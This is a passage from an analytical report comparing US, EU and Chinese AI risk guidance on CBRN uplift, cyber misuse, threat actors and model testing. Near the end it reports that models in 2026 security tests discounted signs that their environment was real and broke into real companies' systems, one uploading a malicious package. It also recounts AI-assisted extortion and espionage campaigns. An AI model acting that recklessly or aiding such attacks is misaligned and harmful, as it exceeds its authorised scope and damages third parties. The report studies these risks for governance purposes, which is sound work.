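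### What trials with people have found

NIST sorts uplift studies by how much of the real work participants do. In some, participants do tasks on a computer. In others, they plan an attack from idea to release without touching any materials. In the most demanding, they work in a laboratory.

The best-known early studies came from OpenAI and RAND, an American research institute, in 2024. Both involved planning and finding information in text, and neither included laboratory work. NIST cited these and similar studies in the Profile and concluded that models gave minimal help beyond what a search engine offers. It limited this conclusion to the models of the time, which developers have since replaced, so the finding is now mainly of historical interest.

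More recent research has found large effects on computer-based tasks. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) compared novices who had access to language models with novices limited to ordinary internet resources. Accuracy on the biology tasks was over 17% with models and about 5% without, and novices with models often came close to human experts or beat them. On one coding task, the average score was 0.78 with models and 0.17 without.

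The researchers say the novices with models were 4.16 times more accurate. That figure seems to be an odds ratio; the ratio of the two percentages is about 3.4. The one exception was a long-form virology test, on which the two groups scored about the same (0.53 with models and 0.58 without).

The best evidence on hands-on work comes from Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people with minimal laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, and randomly assigned 77 to use language models and the internet and 76 to use the internet alone. Participants worked alone for eight weeks in the summer of 2025, in 39 four-hour sessions, on five tasks that together stand in for making a virus from its genetic sequence.

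The researchers gave participants goals but no instructions, and participants had to pick their materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. Everyone could try each task as often as they liked. The models came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and ran without the safety classifiers that developers use to catch dangerous exchanges.

Four of the 77 people with access to models (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). These successes are too few to distinguish a moderate effect from no effect. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two completion rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62. By a rough calculation, a trial of this size would fail to detect a true doubling of the completion rate about 70% of the time.

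Measures of partial progress favoured the models:

| Measure | With models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed the three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |
| Succeeded at growing cells, all participants | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Succeeded at growing cells, those who attended at least 35 sessions | 79.7% | 62.5% |

The difference in growing cells was not quite statistically significant for all participants, but it was for regular attenders. People with models also succeeded at that task about six days sooner, and a larger share of them reached 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked across four of the tasks. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that models made success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after the main results were too thin, so it deserves less weight than the measures they registered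 in advance. Most likely, the models gave modest help and any effect was smaller than a tripling.

The trial tested mainly technical barriers. The researchers supplied the laboratory, the materials and a lawful reason to be there, which an attacker would have to arrange. Five people finished without any AI, which suggests that access to a laboratory and eight weeks of practice help a lot. Half of the participants also had backgrounds in biological subjects, so the group was not made up entirely of outsiders.

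Developers have published little hands-on evidence. Hong and colleagues cite 2025 work by Anthropic among the few earlier laboratory studies, which they describe as tiny, short or both. The frontier models of mid-2025 are now more than a year old, and their successors are much stronger at science, so the trial does not set an upper limit on the help a novice could get today. Because both 2026 studies concern biology, they are weak evidence about chemical weapons and weaker still about nuclear ones.

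### Why knowledge tests and hands-on results diverge

A model can more than triple a novice's test score and still make little difference to their work in the laboratory. This is partly because test-takers are given the questions, whereas novices in the laboratory had to work out what to ask the model and judge whether its answers were any good.

Mistakes also matter more in the lab than on a test, because a mostly right answer can earn partial credit, but an experiment based on it may fail. The models gave useful step-by-step instructions for growing cells, but they often made mistakes in a task that required exact genetic sequences and matching materials. People using the models first requested materials sooner than people without them, but were no more likely to request the right ones.

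Some skills are hard to convey in text. Participants with and without access to AI models named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single model, even though 60% of those with models uploaded images for analysis. Between the second and eighth weeks, people using models came to see them as less helpful, while people without them became more convinced that a model would have helped.

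A trial can also miss a gain on one task when it measures how many people complete the whole chain. If a model improved only the growing of cells, by the observed factor of about 1.25, the share of people who complete all three core tasks would rise from 6.6% to about 8.2%. That is roughly one extra person in a group of 77, too small a difference for a trial of this size to detect.

NIST anticipated this problem in AI 800-1, warning that cheap tests may suggest a dangerous capability that more realistic tests do not confirm. A high score on a biology test is therefore a good reason to investigate further, but it does not measure uplift. The gap between test scores and uplift may also narrow, because a better model would get sequences and materials wrong less often, though a lack of manual skill is harder for a chatbot to fix.

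### What the company would do differently

Suppose the company finds that its model answers a question about a toxic chemical with facts found in any university textbook, and that it refuses every question about weapons but will coach a complete beginner through failed experiments for weeks. If information is the danger, only the textbook answer is a fault, whereas a concern with uplift makes that answer nearly irrelevant and means the coaching needs a careful look.

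NIST's classification supports the concern about coaching. It puts laboratory assistance among the capabilities with major legitimate uses but serious potential for harm, because such help can reduce the expertise a dangerous experiment requires. In the trial by Hong and colleagues, the models' clearest benefit was in growing cells, a routine skill in biology. If a company had only removed weapons data and trained its model to refuse weapons questions, that benefit would probably have remained.

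The two approaches also produce different evidence for an auditor. A company that controls information can show what it removed from the training data, how often the model refuses, and what its search tools can reach. A company that measures uplift has to show whom it recruited, what stand-in task it chose, how the group without the model performed, and how large an effect the trial could have missed. Measuring uplift takes far longer. Hong and colleagues finished their laboratory sessions in August 2025 and published in February 2026, after developers had released newer models. A company that releases several models a year could not run such a trial for each one. It would need faster tests, checked occasionally against laboratory results.

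None of the four texts keeps strictly to one approach. In the Profile, NIST defines the risk by access to information, but on the next page it says the effect on chemical and biological misuse will depend on attackers' main barriers. In AI 800-1, NIST defines the risk by barriers but later suggests filtering some biological data out of training and teaching the model to refuse. It warns that a model may still do well at the dangerous tasks because of what it has learned from related biology. The European text lists CBRN capabilities as a source of risk, separately from the lowered barriers that define the risk.

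TC260 names capabilities as well as knowledge, but the countermeasure that Sheehan and Singer quote is to keep sensitive data on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and missiles out of training. Filtering the training data does not stop a model from looking up such information while answering, a danger that TC260 itself describes.

Some of this mixing is harmless, since a developer can measure uplift and then remove information to reduce it. It becomes a problem when a developer can choose to do only the easier of the two. Under the Profile, a company could cite a small measured uplift as a reason not to filter its data, or filtered data as a reason not to measure uplift. A signatory of the European code has less room to do this, because filtering its training data would not show whether its model significantly lowers barriers. In China, a developer that had excluded the sensitive data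 would have carried out the countermeasure in Framework 2.0, even if its model could still give excellent guidance on laboratory work.

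## Separating AI as a cyber weapon from AI as a cyber target

"Cyber risk from AI" can mean that someone uses a model to break into other people's computers, or that someone attacks the AI itself, for instance by corrupting the data it learns from. If the hypothetical company's model helps a criminal write software that locks a hospital's files, the hospital is the victim, and the company's own systems may have worked as designed. If a saboteur slips doctored documents into the company's training data, the victims are the company and its customers. To prevent the hospital attack, the company has to know what criminals want from a model and whether its own can provide it, while keeping out the saboteur is closer to ordinary security work.

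An auditor who hears that a company "addresses cybersecurity" has to ask whether that means preventing the use of its AI models in cyberattacks or protecting the models themselves from attack. The two problems overlap when somebody steals a model, because the thief can then use it for attacks without the developer's controls.

| Guidance | AI as weapon | AI as target |
|---|---|---|
| Generative AI Profile (US, 2024) | Half of one entry | The other half |
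| AI 800-1 (US, 2025 draft) | A 12-page appendix | An objective on preventing unauthorised access, "if necessary" |
| Cyber AI Profile (US, 2025 draft) | Advice to organisations that may be attacked | Advice to organisations that run AI |
| Code of Practice (EU, 2025) | One of four risks that every signatory must assess | A commitment on securing the model |
| Framework 1.0 (China, 2024) | Two entries | At least seven entries |

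### Where NIST puts each meaning

NIST's Generative AI Profile covers both risks in a single entry, information security. Half of the entry concerns AI lowering the barriers to hacking, including by automating the discovery of software flaws. The other half concerns a larger "attack surface", the set of places where an intruder can try to get in, and the resulting danger to training data, code and model weights. A company could therefore write at length, and truthfully, about protecting its AI systems and leave readers thinking that it had also addressed the use of AI for hacking.

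*The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (2026), a classification for people who audit AI systems, links the Profile's entry to its "Security and Misuse" category, which it divides into attacks specific to AI, conventional system security, and harmful misuse. An auditor can use this division to split the Profile's entry and ask for separate evidence on each part.

AI 800-1 separates the two much more clearly. Its Appendix E covers the use of a model to assist or automate attacks on others, and discusses the developer's own security only where that affects misuse. Security and misuse are more closely connected here than for biological weapons, since people who want a model for hacking may be able to hack the developer. If a company relies on keeping its model behind an API, NIST wants it to check that its defences would stop the attackers it is worried about.

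NIST published its newer text, the *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence* (Cyber AI Profile), as a preliminary draft in December 2025. It applies the agency's general cybersecurity framework to securing AI systems, using AI for defence, and withstanding attacks by people who use AI. The profile is for any organisation with computers to protect, so it can help a bank prepare for faster and more convincing phishing, but it doesn't explain how a developer can judge whether its own model makes phishing worse. The detailed American guidance on that question is still Appendix E, in a draft that NIST has left dormant.

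### Security as a means to an end in the European code

The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* defines cyber offence as the risk of enabling large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks, including on critical systems. As with CBRN, the definition includes significantly lowering barriers for malicious actors and significantly increasing the impact of attacks. The safety and security chapter requires signatories to identify this risk even if their own search for systemic risks would not have found it.

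The words "large-scale" and "sophisticated" leave it unclear whether the definition covers ordinary crime. If a model helps thousands of petty criminals write slightly better scam messages, the total harm could be very large even though no single attack is sophisticated. The definition's reference to lower barriers probably covers such a model, but a signatory could argue the opposite, and the AI Office has not publicly settled the point.

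The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* commits signatories to protecting their models and hardware because theft or unauthorised access could create systemic risk. Unlike most corporate cybersecurity policies, this commitment is mainly meant to keep dangerous models from people who would misuse them. When a signatory finds a risk unacceptable, it adds safety or security measures and assesses the risk again.

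Attacks that harm only the model's users get less attention. The chapter applies to models, not to the finished systems that other companies build with them, although signatories must consider the software into which a model may foreseeably be integrated. It lists reviewing training data for signs of poisoning or tampering as one possible way to gather information. Article 15 of the AI Act covers the cybersecurity of high-risk systems, but the EU postponed the high-risk rules in 2026. For now, a provider could therefore meet its Code commitments on cyber offence even if a customer's chatbot built on its model were easy to manipulate.

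### Chinese warnings about attackers, remedies for systems

China's *AI Safety Governance Framework v1.0* (TC260, 2024) sorts risks by whether they come from the technology itself or from its use. Most attacks on AI fall into the first group, and most attacks using AI fall into the second. Two entries clearly describe AI as a weapon. One, under cyberspace risks, covers automated attacks, including finding vulnerabilities, cracking passwords, writing malicious code and sending phishing emails. The other puts "cyber weapons" in the same paragraph as nuclear, biological and chemical weapons and warns of attacks on "a wide range of potential targets", a phrase that also appears in Biden's executive order.

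At least seven entries describe AI as a target. They cover theft of and tampering with algorithms, inputs designed to fool a model, poisoned training data, backdoors (deliberately planted hidden ways in), computing infrastructure, the supply chain, and flaws that pass from one model to others built on it. The supply-chain entry is mostly about foreign governments' trade restrictions, which Western security teams would not normally list with threats such as backdoors. In it, TC260 complains of "unilateral coercive measures" such as export restrictions, which can cut off chips and software.

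The imbalance is greater in the countermeasures. For supply chains, TC260 tells developers to track vulnerabilities in hardware and software and repair them promptly. Under the heading on addressing cyberspace risks, it lists only protecting the model from interference while it runs and making sure its outputs handle personal and important data lawfully. Neither measure would stop a user from asking for malicious code. The nearest general remedy is to remove features that people might abuse. TC260 also asks developers to exclude sensitive data on weapons of mass destruction from training and to trace end use to prevent the manufacture of such weapons, but it doesn't mention cyber weapons in either measure.

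Version 2.0 repeated the pattern for open models. TC260 warned that they make it "easier for criminals to train 'malicious models'", but Sheehan and Singer report that the only proposed countermeasure was to strengthen the assessment of security flaws that spread from foundation and open-source models. They call the measures on open-source risks unsatisfying. Checking for inherited flaws protects honest firms that build on open models, but it does not stop criminals from training such models for attacks. According to Geopolitechs, version 2.0 also added practical security steps, such as checking third-party tools for vulnerabilities at deployment.

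One plausible reason for this emphasis is who writes the framework. TC260, a cybersecurity standards committee, worked on version 2.0 with China's national computer emergency response team, which handles attacks on networks. People with that background know how to harden a system, but deciding which of a chatbot's answers would help a hacker is a newer problem and harder to write into a standard.

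In the preface to version 3.0, TC260 gives AI-assisted attacks much more prominence, writing that they may reshape the balance between attack and defence and that dangers in cyberspace are spreading into the physical world. Wang Zhiwei is an official at the Cyberspace Administration's data and technology support centre, which helped draft the text. After its release, he said in a CCTV News item that China National Radio republished, *《人工智能安全治理框架》3.0重点关注这些方面* (2026), that regular professional testing was still lacking for polluted training data, backdoors in open-source components and the strength of safety guardrails. Of these three gaps, only the one in guardrail testing bears directly on AI as a weapon.

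### How NIST estimates the added risk of attacks

NIST's Appendix E provides a method for estimating how much a model adds to cybercrime, and neither the Code nor the Chinese framework contains anything like it. NIST starts by identifying three ways a model could increase the number or success of attacks.

- Automation lets the same attackers do more. Customising malicious software for each victim takes time, for example, and a model might do it for them.
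- Attainment makes each attack likelier to succeed. Carefully targeted phishing emails may work better than generic ones but take longer to write, so many criminals settle for the generic kind.
- Accessibility brings in new attackers. A model that could reliably coach a beginner through every phase of an attack would do this.

The company then identifies the bottlenecks for a particular kind of attacker and asks whether its model removes any of them beyond what existing hacking software already does. Finding a common flaw in a website is far easier than finding one in an operating system, so "can find vulnerabilities" is too vague to describe a capability. The company also has to consider how someone would use the model. An attacker may be able to let a model make thousands of attempts on a copy of the target, but one failed attempt on a closely watched live system may alert the defenders.

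For common kinds of attack, NIST suggests starting from the harm they already cause. The usual risk assessment formula, impact multiplied by likelihood, is impractical when thousands of separate incidents each have their own likelihood. The company can instead estimate the current yearly cost of, say, ransomware, including direct losses, lost business and spending on defences, and then estimate how much the model would increase that cost.

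In NIST's example, a model automates a task that takes up 20% of an attacker's operating time, so an attack that used to take ten hours now takes eight. In 40 hours, the attacker can carry out five attacks instead of four, an increase of 25%. If harm rises in proportion to the number of attacks, the model adds risk equal to 25% of the baseline, or $250 million a year if the baseline is $1 billion a year.

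The increase is 25% rather than 20% because the attacker spends the saved time on more attacks. If a model automates a share *f* of the attacker's time, the number of attacks is multiplied by 1/(1 − *f*), so each equal increase in automation adds more attacks than the one before.

| Share of time automated | Attacks in the same time | Added risk |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.25 times as many | 0.25 × baseline |
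| 50% | 2 times as many | 1 × baseline |
| 80% | 5 times as many | 4 × baseline |
| 90% | 10 times as many | 9 × baseline |

The same model can include attainment and accessibility. Total harm is roughly the number of attackers, times the attacks each one attempts, times the share that succeed, times the damage per success. If an AI model raised each of the first three by 25%, total harm would rise by about 95%, since 1.25 × 1.25 × 1.25 is roughly 1.95. A company that assessed the three effects separately and added them up would get 75%.

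NIST warns that the real relationship is unlikely to be this simple. The effect may be smaller because attackers presumably go for the easiest targets first, so each additional victim is harder to break into. NIST's example also assumes perfect efficiency, but an attacker has to check and correct the model's work. The slowest part of the crime may not be the hacking but another step, such as negotiating a ransom or moving the money, in which case saving time on hacking adds little.

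It may also be larger. Cheaper attacks can attract people who would not otherwise have bothered, and victims who were too small to be worth an expert's time may become profitable. Software attacks can scale without people having to act in the physical world, so a surge in attacks could overwhelm defenders who coped with the old volume. I suspect the upward effects matter more for crude, high-volume crime and the downward ones for attacks on well-defended organisations, but NIST doesn't offer a rule.

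For rare disasters, such as a self-spreading program that shuts down companies worldwide, NIST returns to the usual formula and multiplies the impact by the increase in likelihood. To illustrate with made-up figures, if such an event would cost $10 billion and a model raised its yearly probability from 1% to 1.5%, the added risk would be $50 million a year. The result depends almost entirely on that half-point increase, which has to be estimated from expert judgement and a few past cases.

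This method has the same problem with a rising baseline as uplift trials, because criminals already use AI and last year's losses include some harm that earlier models helped cause.

### Disclosed campaigns and measured ability

Developers' misuse reports give some idea of how real attackers use AI. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2025) describes a criminal who used the company's coding tool to steal data from at least 17 organisations and extort them, sometimes demanding more than $500,000. The criminal apparently did alone what would once have needed a team.

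Three months later, Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* described an operation that the company attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The attackers targeted about 30 organisations. Anthropic estimated that its model did 80 to 90% of the tactical work and that people stepped in at perhaps four to six important decisions per campaign.

Under NIST's formula, 80 to 90% automation would mean five to ten times as many attacks, which almost certainly overstates the effect. Anthropic's percentage describes the share of the work the model did, not the share of human time it saved. People also had to check the model's claims, because it sometimes reported stolen credentials that did not work. The case is good evidence of automation but much weaker evidence of attainment, since the attackers got into only a small number of their targets.

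Amazon reported a broader campaign in *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* (2026). Over about five weeks in early 2026, a Russian-speaking attacker with limited skills used commercial AI services to get into more than 600 firewall devices in over 55 countries. The attacker exploited weak passwords and other basic lapses rather than new flaws, and tended to move on when a target was well defended. AI let this attacker operate at a much larger scale but helped less against harder targets, and both results fit NIST's expectation.

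These reports are a biased sample because they cover only attackers whom a company caught and cases it chose to publish. Nobody can monitor the use of a downloaded open-weight model in the same way. None of the three cases shows how much the same people would have managed without AI, which is needed to judge the marginal risk.

Tests of the models produce clean measurements, but under artificial conditions. The UK's AI Security Institute reported in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (2025) that models could complete apprentice-level cyber tasks about half of the time, up from roughly 10% in early 2024. In April 2026 the institute tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and found that it solved 73% of the institute's expert-level tasks. The model was also the first to finish a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which the institute estimated would take a human expert about 20 hours.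 It succeeded in three of ten attempts and completed 22 steps on average.

How serious a three-in-ten success rate is depends on the setting, as NIST's guidance would suggest. An attacker with five independent tries at that rate would succeed at least once about 83% of the time. But the simulated network had no active defenders, and defenders of a real network might notice the first failure. The tests show that a frontier model could already carry out a long attack on its own in the spring of 2026, and developers have released more capable models since.

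### Break-ins that nobody ordered

In the summer of 2026, models attacked real organisations without anyone setting out to misuse them. The OpenAI agent that broke into Hugging Face was one case, and Anthropic disclosed four more between 30 July and 9 September. According to *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company had told the models in its cybersecurity tests that they were in a simulation, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. One of them, Claude Mythos 5, uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Meta and Google confirmed that their models had also entered real companies' systems during tests.

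Anthropic attributed the incidents partly to the configuration mistake, but it also judged that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment. One can reasonably see this as a laboratory accident, since the models were doing the kind of thing the testers had asked for. One can also argue that it was something worse, because a careful human tester who noticed signs of a real company's network would have stopped.

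The incidents fit badly into guidance that separates weapons from targets, because nobody used the models as weapons or attacked them. NIST AI 800-1 covers only deliberate misuse, so the break-ins fall outside it, even though a test designed under its Appendix E would measure the ability the models displayed. Its advice on safe testing, which is to run such tests in isolated or simulated settings, is relevant, but it doesn't discuss what happens if the isolation fails. *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* has a similar gap. It separates intentional attacks from unintentional failures because they call for different expertise. That would place a break-in by a reckless model under reliability, though the company whose network the model entered probably wouldn't describe it that way.

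*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* gives its signatories more guidance. Loss of control is another of the four risks they must always assess, and it doesn't depend on a malicious user. Signatories must also reassess their frameworks when serious incidents or near misses, including those involving "similar models", suggest that the risks from one of their own models are unacceptable. Another developer's break-in can therefore oblige the hypothetical company to review its framework, even if its model has never attacked anyone.

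Version 1.0 of TC260's guidance already had a category for such behaviour. It listed the danger of AI "autonomously acquiring external resources" under ethical risks, next to self-awareness and attempts to seize control from humans. A model that breaks into a server while trying to finish a test is a much more ordinary event, and it fits more naturally in version 3.0's appendix on agents.

A company usually starts by asking who might misuse its model, but that question has no answer in these cases. The company can cover them by also listing harmful outcomes without naming an attacker, such as "the model gains access to a system whose owner has not agreed". A criminal, a careless employee or a failed test environment could each cause that outcome, and the company would have to show what prevents it in each case.

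## Deciding whose misuse counts

To assess deliberate misuse, a company has to decide whom it is worried about, because testing what a beginner can do with a model may reveal little about what a professional could do. In AI 800-1, NIST asks developers to write threat profiles before training, each describing who might misuse the model, the sequence of tasks they would have to complete, where the model could help, and the harm that would follow. One capability can need several profiles because, for example, a criminal gang and a nation state would use automated discovery of software flaws differently.

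### Whom each text names

| Guidance | Weapons | Cyberattacks |
|---|---|---|
| AI 800-1 (US, 2025 draft) | Three sample profiles, all non-state | State-backed hackers, criminals, sellers of hacking tools, activists, individuals |
| Code of Practice (EU, 2025) | "Malicious actors" | "Malicious actors" |
| Framework 2.0 (China, 2025) | "Extremists or terrorists" | Criminals, in a passage on open models |

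NIST's appendix on chemical and biological misuse separates state actors, who often have expert scientists, ample resources and specialised facilities, from non-state actors, who usually lack some of these. Its three sample profiles are all non-state: an organised violent group with some funding, an individual with doctorate-level expertise, and a lone actor or small group with little expertise or money. NIST suggests paying particular attention to less sophisticated actors. The laboratory trial with 153 novices is relevant to the lone actor but provides almost no evidence about people with doctorate-level expertise.

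NIST expects government agencies to supply some of these profiles, since they know more about past incidents and current threats. That is sensible, but an agency is unlikely to list its own government as a possible misuser. NIST's advice to groups other than developers also treats government agencies as law enforcers and partners.

In the cyber appendix, by contrast, NIST borrows the categories that network defenders already use, which distinguish hackers associated with nation states from criminals after money. It then subdivides these groups by skill and by aim, such as espionage or sabotage. States routinely break into foreign networks, so a list without them would miss many of the most capable attackers.

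The EU's *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* does not define "malicious actors", and nothing in the phrase excludes a state. Testers must get at least as much out of a model as the "misuse actors" in the relevant scenario could. Matching a lone amateur is cheap, but a private company may be unable to match a state laboratory, so a signatory has a financial reason to write scenarios about amateurs. The Code quantifies only one outside attacker, a non-state team roughly equal to ten experienced professionals, with several months and up to €1 million. That definition is for protecting the model from intruders, but an auditor could also use it to judge whether a company's cyber misuse scenarios assume attackers who are too weak.

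TC260's phrase "extremists or terrorists", as Jiang quotes it in English, follows the wording of Chinese diplomacy. President Xi's Global AI Governance Initiative of 2023 calls for joint action against misuse by terrorists, extremist forces and transnational organised crime. In that passage, governments are responsible for preventing the misuse.

### When the user is a government

Article 2(3) of the AI Act exempts AI systems supplied or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes", whether by a public body or a private contractor. According to the recital reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 24*, this is partly because the EU treaties leave national security to the member states. The recital also describes public international law as the more appropriate framework for military uses.

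The Article 2(3) exclusion covers only systems that are "exclusively" military, so it does not cover a system that a company sells to both an army and a hospital. It also applies to systems, while the duties on weapons and cyber misuse apply to general-purpose models. If a company sells its general-purpose model to a defence ministry, which builds a planning tool with it, the tool falls outside the Act, but the company still has Article 55 duties for the model, which remains on the general market.

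A special version for the ministry, with fewer refusals, is a harder case. Under the Code, all the versions that together create a systemic risk generally count as one model, including those with few or no safeguards. The company would presumably argue that a version nobody else can buy is exclusively military. The Commission has not publicly settled the question.

The line between national security and ordinary policing is also unclear. According to Verfassungsblog's *The AI Act National Security Exception*, the exception's wording dates from the last stage of negotiations, and national and public security are hard to tell apart in practice. A police counter-terrorism unit and a domestic intelligence service might use the same model on the same messages, yet only the intelligence service would have a good claim to the exception. The exception also contravenes earlier EU case law, according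 to the same article, so a future ruling could narrow it.

The American carve-out came from Executive Order 14110, which directed the Commerce Department to produce guidelines for testing models, "except for AI used as a component of a national security system". Federal law uses that term for systems that handle intelligence, military command or weapons. NIST wrote AI 800-1 with that limit in place.

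China has no single AI act, and its military exclusions are spread across several laws and measures. The Interim Measures cover services offered to the public, so they do not apply to a model that the army runs on its own computers. The Cybersecurity Law and the Data Security Law leave military networks and military data to separate rules from the Central Military Commission, which commands the armed forces. A Chinese developer that supplies the military therefore answers to a different authority for that work, and an outside auditor cannot learn about it from the filing procedure.

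### What a government may do that a private user may not

The difference is clearest in hacking. Someone who uses a model to break into another person's network commits a crime in all three jurisdictions. An intelligence service may do the same to a foreign target if its own country's law permits it, though the target's country will regard it as a crime. Armed forces may also use a model to analyse intelligence or plan strikes, within the law of armed conflict.

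Treaties prohibit chemical and biological weapons even for governments, so a developer could defend a rule that refuses every customer help with biological weapons. A rule that refuses all offensive cyber work, however, would exclude customers whose work is lawful.

For these customers, the supplier's terms of use may be among the few outside limits on what they do with a model. In February 2026 the US Defense Department and Anthropic disagreed over those terms. The department wanted to use the company's models for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused to drop restrictions on mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. In response, the administration told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products and declared the company a supply-chain risk, and Anthropic went to court.

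The dispute concerned surveillance and autonomous weapons, not a government seeking help with a biological weapon or a cyberattack, but it exposes a gap in AI 800-1. NIST counts breaking a developer's terms of service as "unauthorized use" but does not consider what happens when a government customer insists on different terms.

### Whether it makes sense to leave states out

One argument for concentrating on non-state actors is that a model improves their chances of success more than a state's. Someone in a professional laboratory, to take NIST's example, can probably make a known pathogen without a model. A government can also train its own model or use an open one, in which case a commercial developer's refusal would achieve little.

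The other argument is about deterrence. Lu Chuanying, a professor at Tongji University, argues in the March 2026 study by 鲁 and colleagues that non-state actors can shift the consequences of an attack onto others, are hard to trace and need not fear retaliation in kind. They may therefore try things that states avoid to protect their reputation and interests.

The deterrence argument matters more, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose 1,000 people want to carry out a biological attack and each has a 1 in 100,000 chance of succeeding. A model that raises that chance tenfold, to 1 in 10,000, increases the expected number of attacks from 0.01 to 0.1, a rise of 0.09. Suppose also that a single state programme has a 60% chance of producing a working weapon, and the model raises it to 80%. The state's chance grows by only a third, but the expected number of weapons rises by 0.2.

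A state that acquires a weapon may not use it, however. If both kinds of attack did equal harm, the two added risks would match if the state had a 45% chance of using its weapon. If the state's attack did ten times as much harm, a 4.5% chance would be enough. Leaving states out is reasonable if one is confident that deterrence keeps the chance of use well below these figures, and much less reasonable otherwise.

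NIST's point about capable actors is also weakest for new weapons. A state programme may gain little from help with a known agent but a great deal from help designing a worse one, because it has the staff and laboratories to act on the advice. The impact clause in the European definition covers such help.

Deterrence also depends on knowing who was responsible. Lu warns that non-state groups could stage false-flag operations because there are no good ways to trace what a model produced. A state could use the same weakness to hide behind such a group. Deterrence doesn't stop states from attacking in cyberspace. Anthropic, for example, attributed an espionage campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group.

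When the hypothetical company tests ordinary use of its model, it should probably leave state weapons programmes to governments and record that it has done so. It should include state-backed hackers in its cyber profiles, since they can open accounts like anyone else. Before publishing the weights, it should reconsider leaving out state weapons programmes, because one could adapt published weights without the company knowing.

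### The Tsinghua study of non-state misuse

The Tsinghua study contains six essays from the university's Center for International Security and Strategy, written after talks in Munich with the Brookings Institution and the Centre for Humanitarian Dialogue. The Tsinghua centre also does commissioned research for Chinese ministries, so the essays are a useful guide to thinking close to the government, though not an official position.

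Xiao Qian, the centre's deputy director, lists four areas in which non-state actors might misuse advanced AI: cyberattacks, disinformation, CBRN activities and autonomous systems. She treats cyberattacks and disinformation as near-term risks, and CBRN misuse as less likely but extremely severe. As evidence on weapons, she cites RAND tests in which three models from 2024 gave fairly accurate guidance on laboratory work relevant to biological weapons. She acknowledges that records of actual misuse by non-state groups are still at an early stage.

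The terrorist cases in the study mostly involve propaganda. Sun Chenghao, a researcher at the centre, describes a video with an AI-generated newsreader that supporters of Islamic State's Khorasan branch circulated after the March 2024 attack on a Moscow concert hall. He calls terrorist groups' use of language models scattered and experimental, and says it has not fundamentally changed terrorism. These cases are a reason to watch the groups, but weak evidence that they are close to using AI to build weapons.

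Writers disagree about who counts as a non-state actor. Li Qiang, who directs a military law institute at China University of Political Science and Law, uses the term in its broadest sense, which includes companies, universities and charities as well as armed groups. He also writes that non-state actors can hardly be expected to use advanced AI responsibly. He presumably means only violent and criminal ones, since his definition also covers the developers whose cooperation he goes on to recommend.

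Qi Haotian of Peking University questions the division. He argues that promises between governments cannot be enough because models, data, skilled people and cloud services cross borders and move between public and private hands. Li gives the example of the war in Ukraine, where many non-state groups took part in cyber operations on both sides. A developer that found one of these groups using its model would struggle to tell whether the user was a volunteer, a criminal or an arm of the state.

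Several authors still see non-state misuse as the most promising subject for cooperation between China and the United States. Zheng Lefeng, a doctoral researcher at the centre, gives three reasons: both countries face the threat, the subject is fairly technical, and neither would have to limit the other's AI development. The last is politically attractive, but it also means that such an agreement would not restrict either government's own weapons and hacking programmes.

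Zheng compares AI with nuclear weapons. The Non-Proliferation Treaty mainly binds states, but controls on materials and exports also made it very hard for anyone else to build a bomb. He doubts that such controls can work for AI, because models and computing power are already spread across the civilian economy.

### What American and Chinese leaders said in 2026

Zheng wanted the two governments to resume their official AI dialogue, which had stalled after a first meeting in Geneva in May 2024. They moved in that direction six months after the study appeared, when Trump and Xi agreed at their September 2026 summit to set up an AI safety channel (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel as military*).

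On 19 November the presidents met again in Shenzhen and agreed to set up "minimum guardrails" for AI, according to *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), a summary by the news aggregator BigGo Finance. Shortly before the meeting, the United States had tightened its limits on exports of advanced AI chips to China.

The next day, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (Lawder and Chiacu, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, Reuters, 2026). In its account of the talks, China said more generally that AI should stay "always under human control" (Thorbecke, *The AI arms race has a new front*, 2026). No written statement released after the talks included the military agreement, according to Voice of America's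 *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026). By 28 November, neither side had explained how the agreement would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026).

Bessent's version is much broader than the understanding Presidents Biden and Xi reached in Lima in November 2024 about human control over the use of nuclear weapons. It is also vaguer, since "involved" could mean anything from choosing each target to approving a plan that a machine wrote.

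Human control may stop a machine from launching an attack that nobody wanted, but it does not address deliberate misuse, in which the person in charge wants the harm. Qi's proposals are closer to the subject of AI 800-1 and the Code. Qi suggests that both countries could adopt the same basic safeguards on what models produce about chemistry and biology, and that their regulators and researchers could hold limited technical exchanges. Trump gave no details of the Shenzhen guardrails, so it is unclear whether they include similar measures.

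## Testing a model before release

After a company decides whose misuse it worries about, it has to find out whether its model would help those people. Capability tests measure what the model can do when testers try to get its best performance, and safeguard tests measure how much of that capability a user can use despite the safeguards. AI 800-1 and the European code cover both. Tests under the Chinese filing standard mostly check whether the model gives acceptable answers to a list of questions.

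### NIST's sequence, from cheap tests to costly ones

In Objective 4 of AI 800-1, NIST suggests testing a model during training, after training, and again when it becomes part of a product.

1. It picks tasks that match its threat profiles and asks experts whether they resemble the real thing.
2. It runs cheap, mostly automated tests, after adjusting the instructions, tools or training to get the best performance it can.
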